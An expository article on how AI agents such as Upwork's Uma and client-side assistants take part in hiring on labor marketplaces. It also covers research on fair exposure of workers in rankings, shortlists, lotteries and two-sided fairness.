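# Fairness to clients and workers when AI agents mediate hiring on labor marketplaces

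## How AI agents take part in hiring on labor marketplaces

An online labor marketplace is a website or app where people who need work done find people who offer to do it. The *client* is the person or firm that hires. The *worker* is the person who offers services, whether called a freelancer, tasker, driver or courier. The *platform* is the company that runs the marketplace and earns fees from it. In the past few years, software has taken over parts of the hiring. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. It can search a database, send an invitation, hold an interview or fill in a contract. An agent that acts for someone in hiring is an *assistant*, and the party it acts for is its *principal*.

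Marketplaces differ in who makes the match. On freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Malt, clients choose among named workers. On gig platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, dispatch software offers each ride or delivery to a particular worker, and the client learns who is coming only afterwards. If a courier gets few orders, the dispatch software is the main place to look for an explanation. If a web designer gets few jobs, the platform may have ranked her low, or clients may have seen her profile and preferred someone else. An assistant that gives the client three names makes a freelance marketplace more like a gig platform, because software has excluded most of the candidates before the client chooses.

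A lot of work now passes through such systems. In a survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that 38% freelance, up from 28% a year earlier. The direction of that change is more reliable than its size, because the increase is very large for one year and Upwork makes its money from freelancing. Upwork's marketplace lists more than 18 million professionals (Upwork, 2026) and had 763,000 active clients at the end of June, according to its second-quarter results (Upwork, 2026). That is about 24 profiles per active client. Many of those profiles are probably dormant, but the ratio gives an idea of how much a worker's chances depend on being seen at all.

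### One hire, from job post to rating

Upwork's assistant, Uma, began as a chatbot. It became what the company calls an "AI work agent" in July 2025, according to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that studies working conditions.

The owner first needs a **job post**. She types a sentence, and Uma turns it into a draft with a title, skills and scope. According to Upwork's 2026 hiring guide, more than 70% of new clients use this tool, and high-value jobs from new clients have filled at an 8% higher rate since Uma arrived. Other things on the platform changed over the same period, so Uma may not account for the whole increase.

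The next step is **search and ranking**. The owner can search for designers by skill, rate or location, and the platform ranks the results. Upwork has also tested having Uma lead the search, and clients in the test could not switch it off.

The assistant's influence grows at the invitation stage. Upwork's *Quick Invites* describes a simpler tool that shows the client the top eight workers for a post and lets her invite them. For clients on the paid Business Plus plan, Uma Recruiter picks the workers, sends the invitations, analyzes the replies and passes on the top three to five, all within six hours. Upwork (2024) had promised a shortlist within two business days. Business Plus accounted for 8% of the value of work on the marketplace in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures Upwork (2026) gave investors. Automatic shortlists reach beyond that share, because Upwork extended them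 to the Basic plan in May, as Ng and Jaffe (2026) report in *Upwork Updates Spring 2026*.

Most of the six hours is spent waiting for workers to reply. According to Upwork's instructions for Business Plus, the search for candidates takes a few minutes, while proposals take a few hours to arrive, depending on how quickly the invited workers respond. A designer who is asleep or busy with another client may reply too late to make the shortlist, however well she fits the job.

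Workers bid for jobs by submitting proposals, which Upwork's Uma can help write. Upwork limits free use of this help each week but lifts the limit for workers who pay for a Freelancer Plus plan. Under terms in force since September 2025, as Eurofound summarizes them, workers may not pass off AI-generated content as their own original work. The terms also forbid workers and clients to exchange contact details or talk outside the platform before a contract starts, even if the client asks, and a breach can lead to permanent suspension. A worker whom the software overlooks therefore has no permitted way to bypass it and reach a client she has found on the platform.

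Since summer 2025, clients have been able to give Uma their questions and have it interview workers during the proposal stage, which Upwork (2025) calls instant interviews. Uma scores each interview and sends the client the score, a summary, a transcript and the recording. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that it would also make recommendations. According to Upwork's help page *Take an instant interview*, the interview replaces the worker's cover letter and must be in English. The page also states that interviews focus only on what workers say about their skills and experience, "not on how you look, sound, or where you're from." That is a design goal for the scoring and cannot bind the client, who receives a video of the interview. The English-only rule also makes the interview easier for workers from some places than from others.

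Clients must decide whether to use instant interviews before a job post goes live. According to Upwork's *Use instant interviews*, a client who later changes their mind must delete the post and write a new one, and workers who have already applied may have to apply again.

The **offer** comes after the client has picked a worker. If the two have talked by video on Upwork, Uma can use details from the meeting to help draft the contract. The client presses the button to hire, and the worker accepts or declines.

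When the job ends, the client and the worker each leave a **rating**, which helps to decide later hires. Upwork's guide tells clients to narrow the field using signals that include client feedback and the Job Success Score, which summarizes a worker's record. Uma also summarizes each worker's past jobs on the platform so that clients can compare people side by side, but it has nothing to summarize for a worker with no past jobs there. Clients can mark each name on a shortlist with a thumbs up or down, which helps to refine later shortlists, according to Upwork's *Shortlisting how to find top talent with Uma*.

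It is harder to establish how well Uma does these tasks. Eurofound reported in 2025 that many users found its help generic. It also cited research by Upwork's own institute, which concluded that AI agents still struggled with real tasks and needed close human oversight. Language models have improved a great deal since, so those criticisms may be out of date. Even so, Upwork labels Uma Recruiter a beta on its help page and warns that its results may be incomplete or inaccurate. The company's figures for speed and use also do not show what matters most to workers, how often a shortlist omits someone the client would have preferred.

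### Whose assistant it is

Uma is a *platform's assistant*, meaning that the company that runs the marketplace supplies it. It works for both sides of the same hire. It can write the client's job post, help a worker answer that post, and then interview and score the worker for the client. We consider later whether one assistant can be loyal to everyone involved.

A *client's assistant* is an AI agent that the client brings to the marketplace, typically a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Upwork opened its marketplace to these assistants in 2026, starting with an app for ChatGPT in April. On June 17 it added a connector for Claude. Upwork announced that users could describe a project, receive a shortlist and create a job post inside the conversation, then go to Upwork's site to make the hire. On August 10 it launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard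 that lets AI tools use outside services directly. According to Upwork (2026), any compatible assistant could then search for workers, post a job, summarize proposals as they arrived and prepare an offer.

A client who uses her own AI assistant is probably still subject to the platform's ranking, at least in part. The assistant can phrase the search well and compare the workers in the results, but it finds them through Upwork's server, so it cannot consider anyone the server doesn't return.

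Workers can also use the MCP server. A worker's assistant can flag suitable jobs, draft proposals, bring up messages from clients and submit finished work. A client's assistant may now write the job post, workers' assistants may draft the proposals, and the client's assistant may then summarize those proposals for the client. By that point, perhaps no one has read any of the documents in full.

In all these cases, a person or firm has decided to hire someone and uses software to do it. Some AI agents also try to hire people themselves. When someone gives such an agent a larger task and it cannot do part of it, it looks for a human who can.

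### Agents that try to hire people

*Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) gives the clearest early account of agents trying to hire, from a March interview with Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown. She said agents were trying to create accounts, post jobs and carry out tasks on the platform. The volume was small. Asked whether they succeeded in hiring anyone, she answered, "They're not very good at it today." She thought they didn't clearly understand the work they were asking for.

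Five months later, Upwork had launched its MCP server, which gave such agents an official way to connect. Peter Sanborn, then its chief business officer, said at the launch that one of the reasons for building it was that agents had been trying to log in for their users. Every connection runs through an authenticated Upwork account, and one customer quoted by Upwork says that he sees a preview of each action that changes anything and must explicitly confirm it. If this is how it works for everyone, an agent like the one in March now acts as a client's assistant, and an identifiable person approves any changes it makes.

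Upwork told investors in November that the value of work started through the MCP server rose by more than 150% from September to October, two months after launch. The company's prepared remarks did not give the starting value. The figure also combines work from owners who asked Claude to find them a designer with work from agents that decided to hire on their own, so it does not show how common the second case is. On the day it reported the figure, Upwork also opened a public beta of Upwork Now, which connects an AI agent or a client with workers who are online and ready to start immediately.

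Other companies have built marketplaces for agents from the start. One is RentAHuman, which Pereira's *RentAHuman.ai* (2026) described as a new platform in February. Its tasks are physical, such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package, and iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) reported in October that they tend to be short. The client sets the task and the proof required, then picks a worker or, in the site's words, can "let your AI agent make the match." The money stays in escrow until the client approves the proof. The site advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026. Creating a profile takes a few minutes, so the number gives some indication of how many people would like such work but almost none of how many have been paid for it.

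For workers, the practical difference is who can answer for the choice. With Upwork's server, a person should have confirmed the offer. When an agent makes the match, a worker who was passed over may have no one to ask, because it's possible that no person looked at her profile.

### Relevance, fairness and the length of the list

Any ranking or shortlist needs a measure of who suits the job. *Relevance* is a worker's estimated fit to a job, which a system computes from profiles, past jobs and ratings. Designers of rankings usually use it as a proxy for merit, though the estimate can be wrong. *Exposure* is the attention a worker can expect from a given place in the results.

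Two standard ideas of fairness apply to the exposure workers receive in a ranking. *Individual fairness* means treating similar workers similarly. The difference in exposure between any two workers should be no larger than a fixed multiple of the difference in their relevance, so equally relevant workers receive equal exposure, at least on average over many searches. *Group fairness* means treating groups, such as women and men, comparably. One version compares the average exposure of each group's members. Another compares exposure with relevance, and counts a ranking as unfair only when one group gets less exposure than its relevance would warrant. A ranking can satisfy group fairness but violate individual fairness if it gives women and men the same average exposure but gives two nearly identical women very different exposure.

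A small example shows how a shortlist affects both. Suppose ten designers suit the grooming business: five men with an estimated relevance of 0.81 and five women with 0.80. The platform sorts them by relevance and shows all ten on one page, where each place draws 90% of the attention of the place above it. The men, in the first five places, then receive about 63% of the attention and the women 37%, which is already lopsided for a relevance gap of 0.01. Still, the woman in sixth place gets 90% as much attention as the man just above her, and the client sees all five women.

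If an assistant instead passes on only the top five, the men receive all the attention and the women none. The relevance scores and the sorting are the same, but because of the cutoff, a score one hundredth lower now keeps a worker from being considered. If the estimates are off by a few hundredths, as they easily might be, the line between fifth and sixth place reflects no real difference.

An AI assistant that applies the same estimate to a thousand similar jobs can make exclusion worse by leaving out the same people every time. Clients who look through candidates themselves have different tastes, so a designer whom one client skips may appeal to another.

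Many clients never read far down a page of results, and a client who would have stopped at the third name loses little when an AI assistant lists only three. A shortlist could even help lower-ranked workers if the assistant varied its picks among near-equals or found a good designer who would have appeared on the fourth page of results. A shortlist also doesn't exclude anyone by itself. Upwork, for example, tells clients who use its AI interviews that they can still review every proposal and hire whom they like. The effect on workers left off the list therefore depends largely on how many clients look past the names they are given. Clients have less to prompt them to look further in a chat window, where a few names arrive as the answer to a question.

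*Two-sided fairness* means judging a matching rule by what both clients and workers get from it. In the example, the client has much less at stake than the workers. Replacing the fifth man on the shortlist with the first woman lowers the estimated relevance of one of the client's five names by 0.01, but it determines which of the two workers has any chance at the job.

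## Fair exposure of workers in rankings and shortlists

Clients look mostly at the first few names in a list of workers, often regardless of who is ranked below them. Researchers call this *position bias*. A worker can therefore lose most of her chances over a tiny difference in relevance, as the five women did in the example of the ten designers. Researchers have proposed several standards for dividing attention more fairly and have tested some of them with real recruiters or paid volunteers.

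### Measuring exposure

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give each place $j$ in a ranking a weight $v_j$, the fraction of clients who examine the worker in that place. A platform can estimate the weights by experiment. Without such estimates, researchers often use a standard curve:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

First place then has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50 and sixth place 0.36. A platform may also vary the order from one client to the next. If worker $i$ appears in place $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$, her exposure is the average of the weights she can expect:

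$$\text{Exposure}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

This example adapts one of theirs. Six designers are almost equally relevant to a job: Adam (0.80), Ben (0.79), Carl (0.78), Dana (0.77), Eva (0.76) and Fay (0.75). Dana's 0.77 means that 77% of the clients who run this search would find her suitable. If the platform sorts the six by relevance, the three men get an average exposure of 0.71 and the three women 0.39. The women get 45% less exposure than the men, although their average relevance is about 4% lower.

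If an assistant sends the client only the top three workers, and the client seriously considers all three, each man has an exposure of 1 and each woman has an exposure of 0.

Accuracy measures would not reveal the problem, because both lists put the best-scoring people first. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) similarly argues that software that matches candidates to jobs can have very high average accuracy and still repeatedly demote one demographic variant of the candidates.

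### How much exposure is fair

*Equal exposure* gives every worker, or every group on average, the same attention, which is 0.55 each in the example. The standard ignores relevance, and Singh and Joachims show how this can make lists worse. If the three women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure for the two groups would still produce the same lists, and roughly every second name would be a poor fit. The standard makes more sense when a platform suspects that its scores are biased and cannot correct them, as *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) suggests.

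*Exposure proportional to relevance* requires the ratio of exposure to relevance to be the same for everyone. In the example, the men's exposure would average 0.56 and the women's 0.54, a gap proportional to the difference in their scores. Biega and colleagues base this standard on equity, a principle from economics and psychology that what people receive should match what they contribute.

Singh and Joachims also consider applying the standard to clicks, so that each worker's clicks must be proportional to her relevance. A worker's clicks are roughly her exposure multiplied by her relevance, so this requires every worker to have the same exposure, as the first standard does.

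Fair exposure treats attention as a scarce good that workers compete for. *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* (Wang and Joachims, 2021) describes this as a problem of fair division, like splitting an inheritance. Its model assumes that the people being ranked have no preferences among clients and no limit on how much work they can take, but freelancers have both preferences and limits. First place is wasted on a designer who is fully booked until March, when another worker could have used the attention.

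No single fixed ranking can satisfy either standard when workers are this close, because only one person can be first. Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention over many searches. If $a_i^l$ is the attention worker $i$ gets in search $l$ and $r_i^l$ is her relevance there, a series of $m$ searches is fair when this ratio is the same for every worker:

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m} a_i^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_i^l}$$

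With three places per search, an assistant could shortlist Adam, Ben and Carl for one client and Dana, Eva and Fay for the next. After two searches, each worker has had one place. Exact proportionality would give Adam 1.03 places and Fay 0.97, so this rotation is very close to proportional.

The platform keeps a running total of the attention each person has received and the attention that person was due. It then reorders each new ranking to shrink the gaps, without letting the quality of the list fall below a set floor. Biega and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and on Airbnb listings from Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. One version assumed that only the top-ranked person gets any attention, as on Uber. When everyone was equally relevant, unfairness fell to zero once per cycle, after each person had been first exactly once. When relevance dropped steeply from one person to the next,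 a floor of half the original quality or more prevented any reordering, so the method sorted by relevance.

The method helps most when candidates are nearly equal, which is also when sorting by relevance is hardest to defend. But it can take many searches to bring unfairness close to zero. In the Geneva data, which had 1,728 listings with very similar ratings, this happened only about once every 1,728 searches.

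### Lotteries and re-ranked lists

A platform that wants fair exposure within a single search has to randomize. In Singh and Joachims' method, a standard optimization program finds the probabilities $P_{ij}$ that give clients the best expected list while meeting the chosen fairness standard. The platform can always split those probabilities into a mix of ordinary rankings, from which it draws one at random for each client. In a version of the six-worker example, a mix of two rankings gave men and women equal average exposure and lowered the lists' quality score by only 0.4%.

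The simplest method for a shortlist is to pick three of the six workers at random. Each worker then has a 50% chance of being included, and the average relevance of the shortlist falls from 0.79 to 0.775. This means about 15 more of every 1,000 workers shortlisted are unsuitable. Small losses like this can add up for clients across a whole market.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) takes a moral argument for lotteries from the philosopher John Broome. A person who merits a job has a claim to it, and if two people's claims are equal, fairness requires giving them equal chances. It would then be odd to give no chance to someone whose claim is very slightly weaker. On this view, everyone with a claim should have some chance, and a stronger claim should bring a better one.

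Picking the top three breaks the rule against wiping out weaker claims, and a draw with equal chances ignores who has the stronger claim. Jain and colleagues propose a weighted draw in which names are drawn one at a time, and each person's chance is their relevance divided by the total relevance of everyone not yet drawn. Weighting hardly matters here because the scores are so close. On the first draw, Adam has a 17.2% chance and Fay 16.1%.

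A platform can also give relevance more influence without creating a sharp drop between third and fourth place. In the lottery that *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) recommends, a candidate's chance rises linearly with the score between limits of 0% and 100%, so a small error in someone's score changes that person's chance only a little. If each extra 0.01 of relevance adds ten percentage points, Adam's chance is 75%, Carl's 55%, Dana's 45% and Fay's 25%.

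Other systems re-rank without randomness by setting quotas for groups. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) distinguishes a quota for the top names as a whole from one that must hold at every point down the list. The second, stricter quota matters when clients start at the top and stop early.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn uses the stricter kind. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the pool, it should hold at least $pk$ of the first $k$ places, rounded down, and at most $pk$, rounded up. The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, it takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it takes the best remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum. With the six designers and a share of one half, the order becomes Adam,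 Dana, Ben, Eva, Carl, Fay. The men's average exposure is 0.63 and the women's is 0.47. A gap remains because the method controls how many places each group gets but not how much attention those places draw.

The table shows how each method would fill a shortlist of three.

| Method | Men's average chance | Women's average chance | Carl (0.78) | Dana (0.77) | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
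| Top three by relevance | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.790 |
| LinkedIn's re-ranking | 67% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Straight-line lottery | 65% | 35% | 55% | 45% | 0.781 |
| Relevance-weighted draw | 51% | 49% | 50% | 50% | 0.775 |
| Equal draw | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.775 |

Re-ranking gives the women a place and barely reduces relevance. But Carl, who always got a place before, now never gets one, even though he scores higher than Dana. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025), which also re-ranks lists to make them fair to groups, acknowledges this loss of individual fairness. A lottery spreads the loss across more workers, so each loses less.

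A lottery can also produce lists that look unfair. An equal draw of three from these six leaves out all the women one time in twenty. One all-male shortlist is therefore weak evidence of bias, and an auditor needs many lists. The chance of an all-male list also depends on the size of the pool. Treating each place as a separate coin toss would put it at one in eight, which is too high because each man chosen leaves fewer men in the pool.

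### What happened at LinkedIn

LinkedIn tested its re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn Recruiter, its search tool for people who hire. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw the usual order. For each search, the software based its target shares of men and women on their proportions among the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria.

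The share of searches that met the minimum for each gender at every point in the list rose from 33% to 95%. Under the usual order, the less represented gender held roughly 23% fewer of the top 100 places than its share of the pool would predict. With re-ranking, the shortfall was about 1%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number of positive replies changed significantly. LinkedIn then switched on re-ranking for all Recruiter users.

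This is good evidence that representative lists need not put recruiters off. It is weaker evidence on whether women gained from them, because a recruiter can scroll past a woman in second place as easily as one in tenth. The target also depends on the recruiter's criteria, so if a needless requirement filters out women, the re-ranked list will match a pool with too few women in it.

### Whether clients hire from a fairer list

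Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested the step that LinkedIn had not measured. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a marketplace for errands and odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. They paid 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to act as clients.

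Each participant picked four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. They saw each worker's name, number of completed tasks, share of positive reviews and reliability. All the names were common white American ones, so that race would not affect the result. One group saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, another in random order, and another in the order produced by LinkedIn's re-ranking method, which moved the women up to second, fourth and sixth place. Other participants saw the same lists with the genders swapped.

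The table shows how often participants picked women, who made up 30% of the candidates.

| Job | First pick: TaskRabbit order | First pick: random | First pick: re-ranked | All four picks: TaskRabbit order | All four picks: random | All four picks: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
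| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking helped women most in the first pick, which matters most when a client hires one person. For moving jobs, it nearly tripled women's share of first picks but had a much smaller effect on their share of all four picks. Random order brought a good part of the same gain and needs no data on anyone's gender.

A higher rank helps a worker most when her record is similar to those of the workers listed near her. On one list, the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and re-ranking raised the women's share of all four picks for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. The same share rose from 11.9% to 21.6% on another list, where almost nobody had any experience.

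Prejudice about particular jobs also persisted after re-ranking. Participants still seemed to prefer men for moving furniture and women for staffing events. The swapped lists show this best, because the records were identical and only the gender differed. For moving jobs, women got 28.5% of the picks on re-ranked lists with three women, while men got 30.9% on re-ranked lists with three men. For event staffing, the three women got 32.4% and the three men 27.6%.

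These numbers may not apply to real hiring. The participants earned less than a dollar each and hired nobody. They didn't see prices, and all ten names fitted on one screen. Sühr and colleagues also chose lists on which re-ranking could help.

In TaskRabbit's original order, the top three workers on each of the three lists were men. If an assistant had shown clients only those three names, no client could have picked a woman. People who saw all ten names gave women between 23% and 30% of their picks. On one list, the woman in fourth place would have missed the shortlist by 0.0017, with a relevance score of 0.8485 against 0.8502 for the man in third.

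### When the scores are wrong

A gap of 0.0017 is almost certainly smaller than the error in the scores. Suppose each of the six designers' scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the platform knows nothing else about the designers. Then Dana has a 41% chance of suiting the job better than Carl, and even Fay has a 12% chance of suiting it better than Adam. A platform that always picks the top three ignores this uncertainty.

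*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents a lottery for this situation that takes a range for each candidate instead of a single score, and uses only the order of those ranges. If each designer's range extends 0.03 on either side of their score, Adam's is 0.77 to 0.83 and Fay's is 0.72 to 0.78. All six ranges overlap, so nobody is clearly ahead.

Scores may also be less certain for some people than for others. Jain and colleagues note that a model has less evidence for judging a person when its data contain few similar people. A strong candidate may then score poorly only because those few people did badly.

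According to the work on ranges, people may start to behave strategically once they know that chance plays a part. On a marketplace, for example, a worker could open a second profile to get a second entry in a lottery. A platform that runs lotteries would need to check identities and set a minimum standard for entry.

Platforms often learn relevance from clients' past behavior, such as whom they clicked on or hired. This is a bigger worry than random error, which favors no one in particular. Suppose two workers would each suit 77% of clients, but one is ranked first and the other sixth. Out of 100 clients, all look at the worker in first place and 77 click on her. Only about 36 look at the worker in sixth place, and 27 click. A system that only counts clicks would rate the first worker almost three times as relevant and keep her on top.

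The platform can correct for this by dividing the clicks by the attention: 27 divided by 0.36 is again about 77 per 100. Singh and Joachims point to methods of this sort. The correction cannot work for workers whom an assistant always leaves off the shortlist, because they have no clicks and no attention to divide. Lotteries help here too, since they give every worker with a reasonable score an occasional showing from which the platform can learn.

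Dividing by attention does not correct for prejudice. If clients avoid women for moving jobs, as in the TaskRabbit experiment, their clicks will lead the platform to rate women as less relevant for moving. Singh and Joachims note that the whole 0.03 gap between the men and women in their example could come from 3% of employers being biased. Exposure proportional to relevance would pass that bias on at about its original size, giving the women an exposure of 0.54 and the men 0.56. Sorting by relevance would magnify it, giving them 0.39 and 0.71. Only equal exposure would remove it, but that would also ignore any real differences in fit.

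### Jobs that come only once

Adding up attention across searches works if there are many of them. Biega and colleagues also tested their method on data from a question-and-answer site, where each person appeared in relatively few rankings, and observed that attention took longer to even out. Many freelancers probably also appear in few rankings, especially in narrow specialties.

If 60 designers are nearly equal and each shortlist has three places, a platform that rotates the names can give each designer exactly one place over 20 searches. If it draws names at random each time, about 36% of the designers will still have had no place after 20 searches. Rotation is clearly better for regular work. If there is only one job, however, a lottery gives every designer a 5% chance of a place, while rotation leaves 57 of them with only the promise of a later turn.

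The sums also count every search equally, so a place on the shortlist for a $200 logo counts as much as one for a $20,000 contract, even though the contract is worth more to a designer. A platform could weight each search by the job's expected pay, but it would have to estimate that pay in advance.

The platform has data on every search on its marketplace, so it can rotate nearly equal workers across shortlists. An assistant that a client brings from elsewhere has data only on that client's searches, and perhaps on only one of them. It cannot make up for leaving a worker off one shortlist by including them on a later one, so it can treat nearly equal workers alike only by choosing among them at random.

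### When a language model reads the list

The usual exposure weights are based on people who tire as they read. A language model can take in a whole list at once, and its attention may follow a different pattern. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which fifty AI agents, each acting for a firm with goods to ship, chose among twenty trucking companies every day for 30 days. The agents used small language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

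The agents' choices were concentrated on one company from the first day. The most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. For a given set of companies, the models from all three developers had the same favorite. Neither fixing the list order nor mixing models had a clearly detectable effect on this concentration, though with only five runs the study could have missed a modest one.

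If assistants in hiring behave the same way, unequal exposure comes from preferences the models share rather than from a worker's place on the list. Jain and colleagues discuss a measure of the harm this can do, the *systemic exclusion rate*, which is the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. If ten clients' assistants all pick Adam, Ben and Carl, the other half of the designers are left off all ten shortlists. If each assistant instead makes its own random draw, with equal chances for everyone, a given designer has about a one in a thousand chance of being left off all ten.

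Ezaki and colleagues also varied how many companies each agent could see. With OpenAI's model, the three most popular companies drew between 26% and 31% of recent first choices when lists had up to ten names, and 43% when lists had all twenty. Their share reached 51% with Google's model but stayed between 25% and 31% with Anthropic's at every list length. In earlier examples, short lists shut people out. Here, shorter lists spread the work more widely because they were drawn at random and often left out the favorite.

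Concentration also fell by about a third when agents could see how much capacity each trucking company had left that day. A freelance platform could show an assistant which designers have time for a new project. The comparison has limits, because the simulated trucking companies differed on a handful of numbers, while designers differ in ways that are harder to put in a table. Clients' assistants may therefore disagree more about designers than the agents did about trucking companies.

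Still, the ranking step before the model reads anything looks like a good place to make exposure fairer. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) compared several ways of ordering documents before they reach a language model, including random and exposure-aware ones, and found that the choice of method significantly changed women's share of exposure. On a marketplace, the platform's own search handles this step, even when the client uses an outside assistant. If that search picked at random among near-equal designers, no single favorite could appear on every client's list. Shuffling the names on a fixed list would probably do much less.

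## Trading clients' interests against workers' interests

When a platform gives one worker more exposure, a client may see a slightly worse match. The client's loss was small with the six designers, but it is harder to work out for a whole market because clients want different things and workers have limited time. Researchers who study two-sided fairness add up what everyone gains from a matching rule and compare ways of dividing the total.

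### What each side gains

Let $r_{ij}$ be the relevance of worker $j$ to client $i$, and $x_{ij}$ the attention that client pays to that worker. The client's gain $C_i$ and the worker's gain $W_j$ are then:

$$C_i = \sum_j r_{ij}\,x_{ij} \qquad\qquad W_j = \sum_i r_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

A client's gain depends only on the names on her own list, while a worker's depends on every client's list and is roughly the number of suitable clients who notice the worker. Saito and Joachims note in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) that the clients' gains add up to the same total as the workers' gains, so the hard question is how to divide that total. Some studies measure workers' gains more simply, by counting only their exposure.

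Five rules come up often in this research:

- *Maximize the total.* The platform makes $\sum_j W_j$ as large as possible. Only the size of the gains matters, whoever receives them.
- *Guarantee a minimum.* The platform maximizes the clients' total while giving every worker an exposure of at least $E$. Above that floor, relevance decides.
- *Favor the worst-off.* The platform maximizes $\min_j W_j$, the gain of the worker who has least. A large gain for anyone else cannot make up for a small loss to that worker.
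- *Maximize the product.* The platform maximizes $\prod_j W_j$, which is the same as maximizing $\sum_j \log W_j$. A 10% gain counts equally for everyone, so a fixed amount counts for more when it goes to someone with little. If one worker gets nothing, the product is zero.
- *Avoid envy.* No worker would gain by swapping places with another, so $\sum_i r_{ij}x_{ij} \ge \sum_i r_{ij}x_{ik}$ for every pair of workers $j$ and $k$.

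Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, put three of these rules into one formula that covers both sides:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i \psi(C_i) + \lambda\sum_j \psi(W_j)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much workers count relative to clients. The function $\psi(x)$ is $x^\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is positive, $\log x$ when it is zero, and $-x^\alpha$ when it is negative. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the total, setting it to 0 gives the product, and setting it to a very large negative number puts nearly all the weight on the worst-off. A platform can choose different values of $\alpha$ for clients and workers.

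For any $\alpha$ below 1, the result is *Lorenz-efficient*, which means that no other set of lists would raise the total gain of one bottom share of clients or workers, such as the worst-off tenth of workers, without lowering the total gain of another. This rules out equality that comes only from making better-off people worse off.

### Three clients and three workers

Suppose three clients each see one of three workers, A, B and C, who are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to every client. If A can take all three jobs, showing A to everyone gives the clients a total of 2.7. Showing each client a different worker gives them 2.4, which is 11% less.

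The table applies each rule to this case. Half a showing means a 50% chance of appearing to one client.

| Rule | Showings of A, B and C | Clients' total |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | 3, 0, 0 | 2.70 |
| Guarantee half a showing | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.55 |
| Guarantee one showing | 1, 1, 1 | 2.40 |
| Maximize the product of workers' gains | 1, 1, 1 | 2.40 |
| Avoid envy among workers | 1, 1, 1 | 2.40 |
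| Favor the worst-off worker | 0.88, 0.99, 1.13 | 2.37 |

The last row looks odd because C, the least relevant worker, gets the most exposure. This happens because C needs more showings than A to reach the same gain. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) avoids this by comparing each worker's gain with what that worker would get if every client saw them. Favoring the worst-off worker by that measure gives each worker one showing.

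Showing each worker equally often removes envy among the workers but creates it among the clients, since the client who sees C would rather have seen A. The platform can decide by lottery which client sees which worker. Each client then expects 0.8, though one still ends up with 0.7.

Now suppose each worker can take only one job. If all three clients see A, one of them hires A and the other two hire nobody, for a total of 0.9. Showing each client a different worker still gives 2.4. The fair rule lowered the clients' total by 11% without this limit, but with it the rule more than doubles their total.

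In an intermediate case, where A has time for two jobs, the clients do best when two of them see A and the third sees B, for a total of 2.6. The example slightly overstates the harm, because a client whom A turns down can usually search again. She loses time and may miss a deadline, but she seldom loses the whole value of the job.

### What fairness has cost clients in tests

Researchers have measured these losses mostly on films, music and research papers, which any number of people can use at once. The results therefore resemble the first case, in which A can take every job, and probably overstate how much clients who hire people would lose from fairness.

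Making a ranking fairer sometimes makes it only slightly less useful. Wang and Joachims ranked random sets of 15 films for two groups of viewers. They required films with Black lead actors and films with white lead actors to receive exposure in proportion to each group's average relevance, and also protected the less well-served group of viewers. Viewers' average gain fell by about 2%, from 1.518 to 1.489, while the measure of unfairness to the films fell from 0.186 to zero.

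A minimum guarantee can also be cheap. Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, compare theirs to a minimum wage, which protects the people at the bottom without making incomes equal. If $m$ clients each see $k$ names and there are $n$ workers, the highest minimum the platform can promise everyone is:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{mk}{n} \right\rfloor$$

FairRec starts with a minimum number of showings per worker and makes that many copies of each worker. Clients then take turns picking the best remaining worker who is not already on their list. Once the copies run out, or a client's list already includes every worker left, FairRec fills the remaining places by relevance. It guarantees almost all workers the full minimum and every worker at least one showing.

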